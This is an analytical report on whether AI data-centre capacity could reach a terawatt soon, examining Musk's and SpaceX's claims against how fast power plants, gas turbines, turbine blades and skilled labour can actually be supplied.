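# Could AI Capacity Reach a Terawatt Within a Few Years? Power Plants, Turbines, Grid Equipment, Chips and Rockets

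## What would a terawatt of AI capacity mean, and who says it is coming?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) usually give the size of a data centre in watts. One building may hold several hundred thousand processors from different makers and years, so outsiders can roughly judge how much computing it does from the electrical power it can draw, but not from the number of processors. AI capacity here means the electrical power that AI data centres can draw. The biggest sites of 2026 have reached about a gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts. A terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts, about twice the average output of all the power plants in the United States.

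Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, said repeatedly in the first half of 2026 that AI computing will soon grow by hundreds of gigawatts a year, mostly on solar-powered satellites, and eventually by a terawatt a year. That growth would need power plants or solar arrays, many chips and, for the part in orbit, rockets, and there are limits to how fast each of those industries can expand. Musk, SpaceX and the journalists who cover them use "terawatt" for several different quantities, so it helps to distinguish these before comparing any industry with the target.

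### Where the meter sits

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which something uses energy, and a watt-hour is the energy used by drawing one watt for an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data centre that constantly draws 1 gigawatt (GW) uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. US power plants generated about 4,400 TWh in 2025, an average of about 500 GW, according to a SpaceX figure quoted in *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), by analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. A terawatt of data centres running constantly would use 8,760 TWh a year, about twice the US total. *To Boldly Go* also estimates that the world's data centres used 340 TWh in 2024, or 1.1% of all generation, which implies a world total of roughly 31,000 TWh. A terawatt of data centres would use more than a quarter of that.

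A power plant's average output can be far below its maximum. A solar farm with a capacity factor of 25% produces a quarter of what it would if its panels were in full sun all year. Keeping a terawatt of data centres running on such farms would take four terawatts of panels, plus storage for the nights.

The data centre has the same kind of gap on its own side of the wire. Musk explained it in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in an interview that Patel published as *Elon Musk*. Newcomers, Musk complained, take the power of one chip, multiply by the number of chips and stop. The example was the GB300, a current AI processor from Nvidia. Networking gear, storage and ordinary processors all draw power beside it. Cooling has to cope with the worst hour of the hottest day, which in Memphis adds 40%. Generators need servicing,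 so the owner wants another 20 to 25% on top of that to cover the machines that are out of action. Musk's total was roughly a gigawatt at the generator for every 330,000 GB300s. That comes to 3 kilowatts (kW) per chip, or about 330 million chips for a terawatt. (He had rounded up a little. His first version was 300 megawatts for 110,000 chips, which would give nearer 370 million.)

An outside figure from Nishball and colleagues supports Musk's estimate. They report that a rack of 72 GB300s draws 140 kW, which is 1.9 kW per chip, including its share of the rack's other equipment. Applying Musk's two margins raises that to about 3.3 kW, a tenth above his own number.

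Between the rack and the generator there is a third place to measure, the boundary of the site. Engineers describe the gap between rack and site with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, the power of the whole facility divided by the power of its computing equipment. SpaceX uses a target of 1.2 when it estimates the size of the AI market in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the S-1 being the document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. The number of chips in "a terawatt" then depends a good deal on the choice:

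| Where the terawatt is measured | Power per GB300 | Chips in a terawatt |
|---|---|---|
| At the racks | 1.9 kW | about 510 million |
| At the site boundary, with a ratio of 1.2 | 2.3 kW | about 430 million |
| At the generator, by Musk's rule | 3.0 kW | about 330 million |

SpaceX tends to measure capacity by the power its computing racks use. It says its two data centre complexes around Memphis, Colossus and Colossus II, have about 1 GW of "compute power", and it mentions the power for running the buildings separately. It also rates its planned satellites by compute power. If the phrase means the same thing in both places, 100 GW of computing in orbit would match ground data centres supplied by about 155 GW of generating capacity. Satellites also use power for things other than computing, but their solar arrays supply it and the 100 GW figure doesn't include it.

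### A terawatt, or a terawatt a year

Someone who promises "a terawatt" may mean installed capacity, the total in place on a given date, or annual additions, the amount built in a year. The difference matters because at 100 GW a year, the rate SpaceX aims for, a terawatt takes ten years to install.

Launching 100 GW a year might never put a terawatt in orbit, because satellites wear out. SpaceX estimates that its present satellites have useful lives of three to five years, and Nishball and colleagues assume five years for an orbital data centre and fifteen for one on the ground. At that rate, the fleet would level off at 500 GW if satellites lasted five years and at 300 GW if they lasted three. Keeping a terawatt in orbit would take 200 to 333 GW of launches every year. Ground data centres also replace their chips, but they keep their buildings and power supplies, while a satellite's solar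 array is lost with the satellite.

### What exists in 2026, and the growth a terawatt would need

Nishball and colleagues count 89 GW of data centres outside China in 2026. This figure overstates AI capacity because it includes all data centres, even those that serve websites, company records and video, but it also leaves out China, the second-largest AI country.

Figures for AI alone are much rougher. In the February interview, Patel remarked in passing that the world had "maybe 20-25 gigawatts of compute". A month later, Musk told an audience in Austin that the world was producing roughly 20 GW of AI computing a year, according to EVXL's *Tesla and SpaceX Launch Terafab Chip Factory in Austin With No Timeline* (2026). Patel was estimating the existing stock and Musk annual production. If both are about right, the stock will roughly double within a year, to somewhere near 40 GW in early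 2027.

A third estimate is lower, but it measures average consumption rather than capacity. Nishball and colleagues put AI at around 0.3% of world electricity generation, or an average of 11 GW. Average consumption is always below capacity because operators don't run every machine at full power, and it also lags behind capacity during a fast build-out. The same analysts expect AI's share to pass 1.7% around 2027, or about 60 GW on average. Forty gigawatts is therefore a usable guess for the capacity of AI alone at the turn of the year, though it could be off by perhaps a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

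Going from 89 GW to 1,000 GW means multiplying by 11, which is three and a half doublings. Over four years the stock would have to grow by 83% every year and double about every fourteen months. Starting from AI alone makes the climb steeper:

| Years allowed | Yearly growth from 89 GW (all data centres outside China) | Yearly growth from 40 GW (AI alone, rough) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 124% | 192% |
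| 4 | 83% | 124% |
| 5 | 62% | 90% |
| 10 | 27% | 38% |

At a steady percentage growth rate, most of the construction comes in the final years. On the four-year path from 89 GW, builders add 74 GW in the first year, 135 GW in the second, 248 GW in the third and 454 GW in the last, which is close to the average power output of the whole United States. So even the more modest-sounding claim, that a terawatt will be installed by about 2030, requires factories able to supply hundreds of gigawatts a year by the end of the decade. Nishball and colleagues' highest projection for capacity installed outside China in 2030 is 338 GW, or growth of about 40% a year.

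### What Musk and SpaceX have said

The claims began on 2 February 2026, when SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI, Musk's AI company. In a statement quoted by the trade publication Capacity, Musk calculated that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kW of computing per ton, would add 100 GW of AI capacity a year. He then wrote that, "ultimately", "there is a path to launching 1 TW/year from Earth", but he gave no year for reaching that rate. The only date in the passage was for cost, with Musk estimating that orbit would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. The news agency AFP noted in a report on SpaceDaily that SpaceX gave no timeline for the first satellites.

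In the interview with Patel and Collison the same month, Musk gave both an amount and a date. Collison asked how much capacity would be installed on Earth and in space in five years. Musk answered with an annual rate, "a few hundred gigawatts per year of AI in space and rising", and said each year's launches would by then exceed all the AI on Earth combined. His answer refers to early 2031 and is the boldest dated claim in the series. He also thought about a terawatt a year could be launched from Earth before rocket fuel ran short, but he didn't say when. The 2030 date for a terawatt came from Patel, who asked how the world would get "a terawatt of logic by 2030". Musk replied only that it would need some very big chip factories.

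On 21 March 2026 in Austin, Musk announced Terafab, which would be a joint chip plant of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. Axios (2026) reported that its goal was a terawatt of computing per year, most of it for use in space. Reports differ on what the terawatt includes. Fortune (2026) described chips for 100 to 200 GW a year on Earth and chips for a terawatt in space, which adds up to more than a terawatt. Nishball and colleagues describe one terawatt in total, four-fifths of it for orbit. They also give dates that Musk had claimed for the start of production (first silicon wafers in 2027, volume in 2028), while Fortune found no timeline for the plant or its output. Even with a start date, it would be hard to infer when the plant would reach a terawatt per year.

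Musk told the audience that launching a terawatt of capacity a year would mean sending about ten million tons to orbit annually, at 100 kW per ton. EVWire quotes him as confident that this needs no new physics. It is less clear whether anyone could make the chips. Nishball and colleagues doubt that the "tera" in the name was ever a specification, and their best guess is that it is branding, like the "giga" in Tesla's Gigafactory.

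SpaceX described its plans more carefully when it addressed investors. In the S-1 it filed on 20 May 2026, which Nishball and colleagues quote, the company called 100 GW a year its "goal over time". In the amended version of 1 June, it wrote that it aims to launch 100 GW each year and compared that to a fifth of US power production. The comparison is accurate, since 100 GW running all year is 876 TWh. The company gave no year for reaching the rate. It expects to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028" and intends to have the first groups in place by the end of the decade, which is much less than a few hundred gigawatts a year by early 2031. It defines Terafab as an initiative with a "long-term goal" of one terawatt of computing hardware a year, and discloses that it and Tesla have agreed on a general framework but have not yet settled any specific project, timeline or budget. SpaceX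 ties reaching a terawatt a year in space to a future base on the Moon, whereas in February Musk had spoken of a path from Earth.

An excerpt from the S-1 that Reuters saw in April warned more bluntly that orbital AI computing "may not achieve commercial viability". US law obliges companies to list such risks, and lawyers tend to list all of them, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX privately expects to fail. SpaceX gave a schedule for the first satellites but none for the hundred gigawatts, which is more telling because a company selling shares has good reason to state a schedule it believes in.

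The largest figure appears in Musk's pay package. On 23 March 2026, two days after the Terafab event, SpaceX replaced an older xAI award with 302,072,285 restricted shares. According to SpaceX, they vest in twelve equal parts as the company's market value rises from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, provided that Musk stays and that SpaceX also completes "non-Earth-based data centers capable of delivering 100 terawatts of compute per year". That is a hundred times Terafab's goal and a thousand times the 100 GW that SpaceX aims to launch annually. The wording is ambiguous because a terawatt is already a rate, so "per year" could refer to total capacity or to capacity added each year. The filing's description gives no deadline. A separate award of a billion shares depends on a Martian colony of a million people, which suggests that the board is willing to set very distant goals. These conditions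 show how far Musk wants to go, but they are very weak evidence about the next few years.

### The argument for leaving the ground

The argument behind all these numbers, as Musk told Patel, is that chip output is growing exponentially while electricity output outside China is nearly flat, so there will soon be more chips than power to run them. The US record partly supports this. Generation grew by 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023, according to SpaceX, and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. Growth of 3% on average US output of 500 GW would add 15 GW a year for all uses. China's generation grew at about twice the US rate.

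Private power plants avoid the grid but not the shortage, because their owners must wait for turbines, and the turbine makers must wait for cast blades. Musk was speaking from experience. To get a gigawatt running for Colossus II, xAI had to combine many turbines, and after permit trouble in Tennessee it built the plant across the state line in Mississippi.

A satellite can avoid much of this in a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night. Its panels are in sunlight almost all the time, with no weather or atmosphere in the way, and it needs no land or utility connection. SpaceX claims that panels in orbit yield more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground. Nishball and colleagues agree that sunlight is nearly constant in that sun-synchronous orbit, with eclipses of up to 35 minutes a day, but note that most satellites in low orbit, including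 most of SpaceX's, are in sunlight only about 60% of the time.

Patel first objected that energy makes up only 10 to 15% of the cost of owning a data centre, so free sunlight saves little. Musk replied that the problem is getting electricity at all, whatever its price. This is the strongest part of the case, because a chip without power earns nothing. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI capacity can bring in $12 billion to $13 billion of revenue a year, so an owner with idle chips would pay a very large premium to get power sooner.

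However, that owner would also pay the premium on the ground. Nishball and colleagues compare Musk's reasoning with the "peak oil" fears of the 1970s, when many people expected production to hit a geological ceiling. Instead, prices rose, which made more expensive sources worth tapping. Fifteen years of flat US generation are weaker evidence of a limit than they seem, because demand was also flat and utilities had little reason to build. Patel estimates that a terawatt of steady solar power would cover about 1% of US land. Musk did not dispute the area but answered that nobody would get the permits, and elsewhere in the interview he blamed import tariffs on panels. Musk also points out that Earth catches only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, which matters for the thousands of terawatts he imagines later, but at one terawatt the issue is who can build faster.

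In February Musk predicted that towards the end of 2026 chips for large clusters would begin "piling up" for lack of electricity. By June Nishball and colleagues had concluded that data centres and power were instead running ahead of the supply of AI chips, and that chip factories would be the tighter limit for the next few years. If they are right, moving to orbit would not help for now, because satellites need the same scarce chips as data centres on the ground. Musk partly agrees. He told Patel that power is the limit until the rockets are ready and that chips are the limit after that, which is why he wants Terafab. His case for going to orbit within a few years therefore depends on power on the ground growing too slowly, even when customers are willing to pay far more than they do today.

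## How long does it take to build a power plant?

A large new gas plant usually takes about three years if its owner already has turbines on order, and six or more if not. Developers who want a large, steady supply for a data centre mostly choose natural gas, because wind and solar output varies and a reactor can take a decade. Owners of idle chips would pay a great deal for electricity, but paying more speeds up only some of the steps in building a plant.

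### A gas plant from decision to first power

The developer needs a site, preferably near both a gas pipeline and a high-voltage line, and then needs studies of its soil, wildlife, drainage and archaeology. *Natural Gas Generators*, a textbook chapter from the University of Texas at Arlington, allows 3 to 12 months for permits. The air permit, which limits the pollution a plant may emit, can take longer. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that it takes a year or more even in Texas, where permits tend to come quickly.

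Supplying the fuel is a separate project. The developer agrees volumes and pressure with a pipeline operator, obtains rights of way across other people's land, and hires contractors to dig the trench, weld the pipe and test it, with testing taking 3 to 8 months. A short link to a pipeline with spare capacity may be quick, but UTA estimates that a new pipeline takes around five years. Turbomachinery International's *Myth* (2025) also says that pipelines and compressor stations, which push the gas along, take longer to develop and build than power plants. Trucks can deliver liquefied or compressed gas in the meantime, at a higher price.

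According to the textbook, makers of industrial gas generators used to deliver within 10 to 30 weeks. Their order books are now so full that a buyer waits about five years for a turbine, and sometimes seven or eight. During the wait, contractors can level the site, pour the foundations and install much of the piping and electrical gear. The core of a heavy-duty turbine weighs 300 to 500 tons and travels by barge or special rail car. Once it arrives, crews set it on its foundation, line it up with the generator and connect the fuel lines, exhaust and cables.

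Testing takes another two to four months, or up to six for a complicated plant. Engineers calibrate the instruments, pressure-test the pipes, check the control software, synchronize the generator with the grid and measure the emissions.

Many of these steps can overlap, so the finish date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Suppose a developer orders a turbine at the start and it takes five years to arrive. During that wait, the developer can get permits, which might take one year, build a short pipeline link, which might take two or three, and lay the foundations. Final assembly and testing then take perhaps another year or 18 months, so the plant starts after six years or a little more. Faster permits would not bring that date forward, because the turbine would still arrive last. UTA gives 6 to 10 years from concept to operation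 under present conditions.

With turbines secured, permits and construction set the date instead. S&P Global (2025) reported that the developer of Homer City, a very large gas plant and data centre campus on the site of an old Pennsylvania coal plant, had its first turbines in production while it was still seeking state permits. It hoped to break ground in late 2025 and start generating in 2027. More ordinary projects allow about three years:

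- A 1.2 GW plant in Texas had a construction start in summer 2025 and completion in 2028, according to the American Public Power Association.
- A 1,425-megawatt (MW) plant in Georgia got its main contractor in January 2026 and should run in 2029, as Cook (2026), in *Oglethorpe Power Appoints Kiewit as EPC Partner for Monroe County Plant*, reported.
- An 850 MW plant in Texas had a planned start in summer 2026 and full operation by 2029, according to Construction Owners' *AECC plans Texas gas plant* (2026).

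All three are owners' plans, so they leave out delays that haven't happened yet, but they agree with the 24 to 30 months that Pandey and colleagues give for building and testing a heavy-duty plant after permitting. A developer that has its permits and turbines at the end of 2026 could be generating power by mid-2029. One that is only now ordering turbines will probably not generate power until after 2030.

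### Why hurried developers accept a less efficient plant

A simple-cycle gas plant takes 12 to 18 months to build, against 18 to 36 for a combined-cycle plant. Both burn gas in a turbine, but a combined-cycle plant also uses the hot exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. A simple-cycle plant is faster to build because it has no boiler or steam turbine, but it is less efficient. UTA gives efficiencies of 30 to 35% for simple-cycle plants and 55 to 60% for combined-cycle plants, so a simple-cycle plant burns roughly 75% more gas for the same electricity.

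For an AI company, building a plant sooner is easily worth the extra fuel. At $4 per million British thermal units, a plausible American gas price, the extra fuel for a gigawatt running all year costs around $160 million. A gigawatt of AI capacity can earn $12 billion or more in a year, so that is less than a week of revenue. *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026) reports that North American developers now favour simple-cycle plants and small combined-cycle plants, which pair one gas turbine with one steam turbine, because both are quicker to develop. Some owners can also add the steam equipment later.

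The steam equipment in a combined-cycle plant raises the output from the same fuel, and so from the same gas turbine, by 50 to 80%. Leaving it off gets one data centre running sooner, but if gas turbines are in short supply, it reduces the total power that a year's production of turbines can supply.

### Solar, wind, coal and geothermal

Solar farms take 3 to 6 years, of which construction takes only one or two, according to Gorgian's *Delivering the Energy Transition*, a summary of work by the US power industry's research institute, EPRI. Permits, local objections and the queue for a grid connection take up most of the remaining time. Battery projects take 2 to 3 years. These are US figures, which Gorgian offers only as a guide.

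Onshore wind farms can also be built within a year or two of approval, but approval may be very slow. SunZia, the 3,650 MW wind complex in New Mexico that started up in spring 2026, had been in development for roughly a decade, according to Climate Solutions News' *Solar and Batteries Dominate the 368 US Power Plants Built This Year* (2026).

Coal plants in China usually take two to three years to build. Consistent with that timeline, China approved more than 100 GW of coal plants in both 2022 and 2023, and its coal and gas additions rose by 75% in 2025. Geothermal projects commonly take five to ten years because developers must drill to check whether a site has enough heat and flow. Even a much faster method would start from a very low rate of construction, since the International Renewable Energy Agency counted only 0.3 GW of new geothermal capacity worldwide in 2025 (IRENA, 2026).

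### Reactors: Vogtle and its Asian counterparts

The two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, about 1.1 GW each, are the standard example of nuclear construction delays. Their owners expected to start them in 2016 and 2017 and to spend $14 billion. The first entered commercial operation in July 2023 and the second in April 2024, both seven years late, and the total cost passed $30 billion. Each took a little over ten years from first concrete to commercial operation.

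Construction began before the designers had finished the detailed drawings. A factory in Louisiana delivered prefabricated sections late and with defects. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors and was by then also in charge of building them, filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Inspectors later found electrical work that crews had to redo. Most of these problems came from building a new design with a workforce that had not built a reactor in decades, so a second pair of reactors ought to go faster. China's experience supports this. Its first reactor of the same design, at Sanmen, took more than nine years. Zhangzhou 1, a later reactor of a Chinese design that builders had already completed elsewhere, took just over five, from first concrete in October 2019 to commercial operation in January 2025.

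Experience doesn't guarantee fast construction, though. South Korea has one of the most experienced nuclear industries in the world, but its Shin Hanul 2 reactor took almost eleven years, from 2013 to 2024, partly because of safety reviews and changes in government policy.

Boyer, also writing for EPRI, estimates in *Project Development & Execution* that a new nuclear plant takes around a decade. At the best recent Chinese pace of five years, a large reactor would open in 2032 if builders poured the first concrete in 2027. Large reactors can therefore add to the power available in 2030 only if they are already under construction. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* reports that builders started on just over 12 GW of nuclear capacity in 2025.

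### What the world adds in a year

Most new capacity is solar, which produces much less on average than its maximum, so the table gives both figures. It leaves out batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

| | World | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar added in 2025 | 511 GW | 315 GW | 27 GW |
| Wind | 159 GW | 119 GW | about 5 GW |
| Coal, gas, nuclear, hydropower and other | about 139 GW | about 109 GW | about 6 GW |
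| Total, maximum output | about 809 GW | 543 GW | about 38 GW |
| Total, average output (estimate) | about 180 GW | about 130 GW | about 12 GW |
| Expected in 2026, maximum output | about 740 GW | 400 GW | about 47 GW |
| Expected in 2026, average output (estimate) | about 170 GW | about 100 GW | about 15 GW |
| Years to supply a steady terawatt at the 2025 rate | 5 to 6 | 8 | about 80 |

The world total comes from dividing the 693 GW of new renewables by their 85.7% share of all growth, both given in UNFCCC's *Renewable power generation records its fastest growth ever*. The IEA counts more solar, 634 GW, probably because it uses the panels' rated capacity rather than what reaches the grid. The Chinese figures come from China's National Energy Administration, as reported in The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). Coal and gas made up about 93 GW of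 the Chinese total, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026).

The figures for average output are rougher. Chinese plants ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full output in 2025, or 36% of the year, according to Xinhua (2026). Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reported that wind and solar made up 47.3% of capacity but produced only 22% of the electricity. This implies that they averaged about 17% of their maximum output and all other plants about 53%. Worldwide, solar output rose by 600 TWh in 2025, or 68 GW on average. The remaining estimates assume that wind turbines average 27% of their maximum output worldwide and 35% in the United States, American solar farms 25%, and other plants about half.

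Even if every power plant finished worldwide in 2025 had served only AI, reaching a terawatt at that pace would take five or six years. Other customers want the electricity too. According to the IEA, solar met about 70% of the growth in world generation in 2025, which implies that generation for all purposes grew by roughly 860 TWh, or 98 GW on average. The four-year path to a terawatt would need 454 GW in its last year alone.

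Solar construction is not speeding up either. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 547 GW of new solar in 2026, the first fall in more than a decade, and only 632 GW in 2030. The main cause is a Chinese reform that makes solar and wind producers sell at much lower market prices. Solar lacks profitable buyers rather than panels or builders, and a rich new customer could change that. The agency forecasts 3.6 TW in total for 2026 to 2031, according to *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). At the recent world average of about 11% of maximum output, those panels would supply some 400 GW, though they might supply twice that in very sunny places.

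China's power industry association expects the country to add 400 GW of generating capacity of all kinds in 2026, according to Yicai's *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half* (2026). Official totals in National Business Daily's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026) imply that China had added about 270 GW by the end of October, including roughly 130 GW of solar and 70 GW of wind. To meet the forecast, it would need to add another 130 GW in November and December. The same figures imply that it added about 140 GW in those two months of 2025.

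American plans are less dependable. In mid-2025, developers told the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) that they would add 64 GW that year, including batteries (EIA, *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from*, 2025). They added 53 GW. In February 2026, EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reported that developers planned to add 86 GW that year, including 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas. By November, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that solar capacity would grow by only 31 GW over the year and wind by 10 GW. It also forecast that total generation would rise by 114 TWh, or 13 GW on average, close to the 15 GW in the table.

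In 2002, US developers added 58 GW of capacity, 57 GW of it gas-fired. Gas plants can run almost all year, so the new plants could have supplied more than 50 GW around the clock, over three times the average output expected from the 2026 additions. At the 2002 rate, reaching a terawatt would still take 18 or 19 years.

### Who would do the work

Building power plants also requires people who can weld high-pressure pipe and wire a switchyard. The 1,425 MW plant in Georgia will employ 1,200 skilled workers at its peak, according to Cook. A 600 MW plant in West Virginia will create 500 construction jobs (Pattanaik, 2026, *Kindle Energy starts construction on $1.2bn Wolf Summit Energy project*). Both plants need a little over 0.8 workers per megawatt. Vogtle had about 9,000 workers at its peak for 2.2 GW, or roughly five times as many per megawatt.

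If American builders started 100 GW of combined-cycle plants every year and each plant took three years, they would have 300 GW under construction at once. Even if crews averaged half their peak size, that would require about 125,000 workers. This is conceivable in a country with around 800,000 electricians, 500,000 plumbers and pipefitters, and 450,000 welders. But nearly all of them already have jobs, many have never worked on a power plant, and data centre builders need the same electricians.

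Burns & McDonnell, which builds gas plants, warns that delays in finding labour can seriously disrupt a schedule when many projects need crews in the same season. GridLab (2025), a US energy consultancy, lists engineering and construction services among the bottlenecks that turbine makers cannot fix by expanding their factories. Higher pay can draw workers from other building sites within months, but training new ones takes longer. An electrician's or pipefitter's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, so someone who starts in early 2027 would qualify in 2031 or 2032.

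## How fast can gas turbines be made?

Three companies make most of the world's heavy-duty gas turbines: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. Together they produce roughly 55 GW a year, and the expansions they have announced would bring that to nearly 80 GW around 2030. Even if AI companies bought every turbine, a terawatt would take 18 years at the current rate, or 13 at the expanded one. Higher prices should increase production, but slowly, because few foundries can cast the hottest parts and the manufacturers, having been through two slumps, are wary of overbuilding.

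### Inside a heavy-duty turbine

A gas turbine works like a jet engine that turns a shaft instead of pushing an aircraft. A compressor squeezes air to around twenty times atmospheric pressure. Burners add natural gas and light it, and the hot gas flows through alternating rows of vanes and blades. The fixed vanes steer the gas onto the blades, which are attached to the rotor and turn it. About half of the power the blades produce drives the compressor, and the rest turns the generator.

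Hotter gas makes a turbine more efficient, so designers have raised its temperature at the first row of blades to about 1,600°C in the newest models. The nickel alloys in those blades melt at about 200 to 300 degrees less than that. The blades stay solid because air from the compressor flows through narrow channels inside them and out of tiny holes, covering the surface with a cooler film, and because a thin ceramic coating keeps out some of the heat.

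The blades also carry a heavy load. A 10-kilogram blade circling 1.2 metres from the axis at 3,600 turns a minute, the speed of a large American turbine, pulls on its root with a force of about 170 tonnes. Under such a load, hot metal slowly stretches, or creeps, and it tends to fail along the boundaries between the small crystals that make up ordinary metal. For the hottest rows of some turbine models, foundries therefore cast each blade as a single crystal, which has no such boundaries. Other models use blades whose crystals all run lengthwise, which are easier to cast and nearly as strong in the direction of the pull.

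To make a single-crystal blade, the foundry moulds a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels and forms a wax blade around it. Workers or robots dip the wax repeatedly in ceramic slurry to build up a shell, then melt the wax out. The foundry pours in molten alloy under vacuum and lowers the mould very slowly out of the furnace, so the metal freezes from the bottom up. A narrow spiral at the base lets only one crystal grow into the blade. Afterwards the foundry dissolves the core with a caustic solution, X-rays the part, and sends it for drilling and coating.

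Large blades are harder to cast than the small ones in aircraft engines, because thick metal cools slowly and has more time to form stray crystals and other defects. A foundry has to throw away defective blades, so buying a second furnace doesn't immediately double the number of good ones. The foundry also needs people who know how to adjust the process, and the turbine maker must test and approve the parts before using them.

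The rotor is also difficult to make. Its discs begin as very pure ingots of steel or nickel alloy, which a forging company squeezes into shape under a giant press. Only a few presses in the world can handle the largest nickel pieces, and the same companies make parts for aircraft, ships and nuclear reactors.

### Do only three companies cast the blades?

Musk told Patel in February that only three companies cast turbine blades and vanes, that all of them had huge backlogs, and that SpaceX and Tesla would probably have to make their own. He was probably thinking of the American companies Howmet Aerospace, Precision Castparts and Consolidated Precision Products. These three do dominate the independent supply of large castings to Western turbine makers.

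More than three companies worldwide cast large turbine blades, though. Doncasters, a British company, makes them, as do Chinese foundries such as Anhui Yingliu, which supply blades for Chinese turbines and to some foreign customers. A few turbine makers also have their own casting operations. Musk's claim is literally wrong, but he is right that a handful of foundries limit how fast the whole industry can expand. A turbine maker can't easily switch to a new foundry, because each blade design needs its own tooling and months of trials, and a blade that breaks can wreck a machine worth well over $100 million.

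Those foundries also have two other large groups of customers. Airlines and aircraft makers need blades for jet engines, often cast in the same buildings. Owners of existing power plants need spares, since the hottest blades in a constantly running turbine wear out after roughly three or four years. Every new turbine therefore takes up a little casting capacity for decades. A plant serving a data centre runs nearly all the time, so it uses up blades faster than one that runs only on hot afternoons.

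### What the makers have sold and what they can build

A turbine maker's backlog is the set of machines that customers have ordered but not yet received. GE Vernova also sells slot reservations, which hold a customer's place in the factory's schedule while the customer arranges permits, fuel and finance. If the project goes ahead, the reservation becomes an order.

In July, Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the company was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031. The 116 GW almost certainly includes reservations as well as orders, because the earlier figures in the series did. The combined total was 55 GW in mid-2025, 62 GW that September and 83 GW at the end of the year, so it more than doubled in the twelve months to the 116 GW report. *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows*, published by Utility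 Dive in October 2025, breaks the 62 GW into 29 GW of orders and 33 GW of reservations. If the proportions have stayed the same, about 54 of the 116 GW are orders.

Siemens Energy had a gas-turbine backlog of 69 GW at the end of June, after booking 15 GW and shipping 6 GW that quarter (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Mitsubishi had 35 GW of its large models on order in August and planned to double its manufacturing capacity (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*).

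| | GE Vernova | Siemens Energy | Mitsubishi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog, mid-2026 | 116 GW, with reservations | 69 GW | 35 GW, large models only |
| Backlog without reservations | about 54 GW (estimate) | up to 69 GW | up to 35 GW |
| Output per year | about 20 GW | about 24 GW | about 12 GW (estimate) |
| Planned output per year | 24 GW | more than 30 GW | about 24 GW (estimate) |
| Planned date | 2028 | 2028 to 2030 | about 2028 |
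| Years to clear the backlog at present output | almost 6 | about 3 | about 3 (assumed) |

The output figures are less certain than the backlogs. GE Vernova's 20 GW a year is the rate it planned to reach in the second half of 2026, and Utility Dive reported in October 2025 that the company had added hundreds of factory workers and machines to reach it. At 20 GW a year until the end of 2027 and 24 GW a year after that, GE Vernova would finish the 116 GW in its order book in the second half of 2031, which roughly fits with its selling 2031 slots now.

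The table's figure for Siemens Energy is one quarter's shipments multiplied by four, which may be too high if the quarter was unusually busy or included many smaller machines. At that rate, its backlog would last 2.9 years, in line with the lead times of "three years or more" that its executives describe. The Mitsubishi figure is based on the assumption that its backlog would last equally long, and its planned output is double that figure. In September 2025, Mitsubishi's chief executive said the doubling would take about two years, so 2028 allows for some delay.

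The autumn results mostly give orders in money rather than gigawatts. *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GE Vernova took $29.3 billion of orders in the third quarter, almost twice as much as a year before, and that its total backlog reached $197 billion. Those sums include grid equipment, wind turbines and decades of maintenance, so they can't be converted into gigawatts of gas turbines. Gas turbine orders may have slowed a little, judging by the headline of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*. Slower ordering would still leave a long queue, because in the second quarter GE Vernova's backlog grew by 16 GW even after shipments, and Siemens Energy booked two and a half times as much as it delivered.

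### From backlog to terawatt

The three backlogs add up to 220 GW, or 22% of a terawatt. Without GE Vernova's reservations, the total is closer to 160 GW. Many of these turbines will go to utilities in the Middle East, Asia and Europe to replace coal plants or supply homes and factories.

There is little evidence on how much of the turbine backlog is for AI. Particle News' *GE Vernova beats on revenue, reaffirms outlook as orders jump*, a brief digest from October 2025, attributes about a third of the company's paid reservations to large cloud companies. This is only a rough guide to the whole industry. It could be too high because GE Vernova's American customers probably include more data centre builders than its rivals' do, or too low because it leaves out utilities that order turbines to supply data centres. A third of the three makers' combined backlog would be 73 GW.

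The calculation for a terawatt also depends on how many of the plants are combined-cycle. If the makers' figures cover the gas turbines alone, steam equipment would add 50 to 80% to the capacity that the same factories can support:

| Yearly output of the three makers | Years to a terawatt, gas turbines alone | Years to a terawatt, all combined-cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 56 GW (now) | 18 | 10 to 12 |
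| 78 GW (planned, about 2030) | 13 | 7 to 9 |
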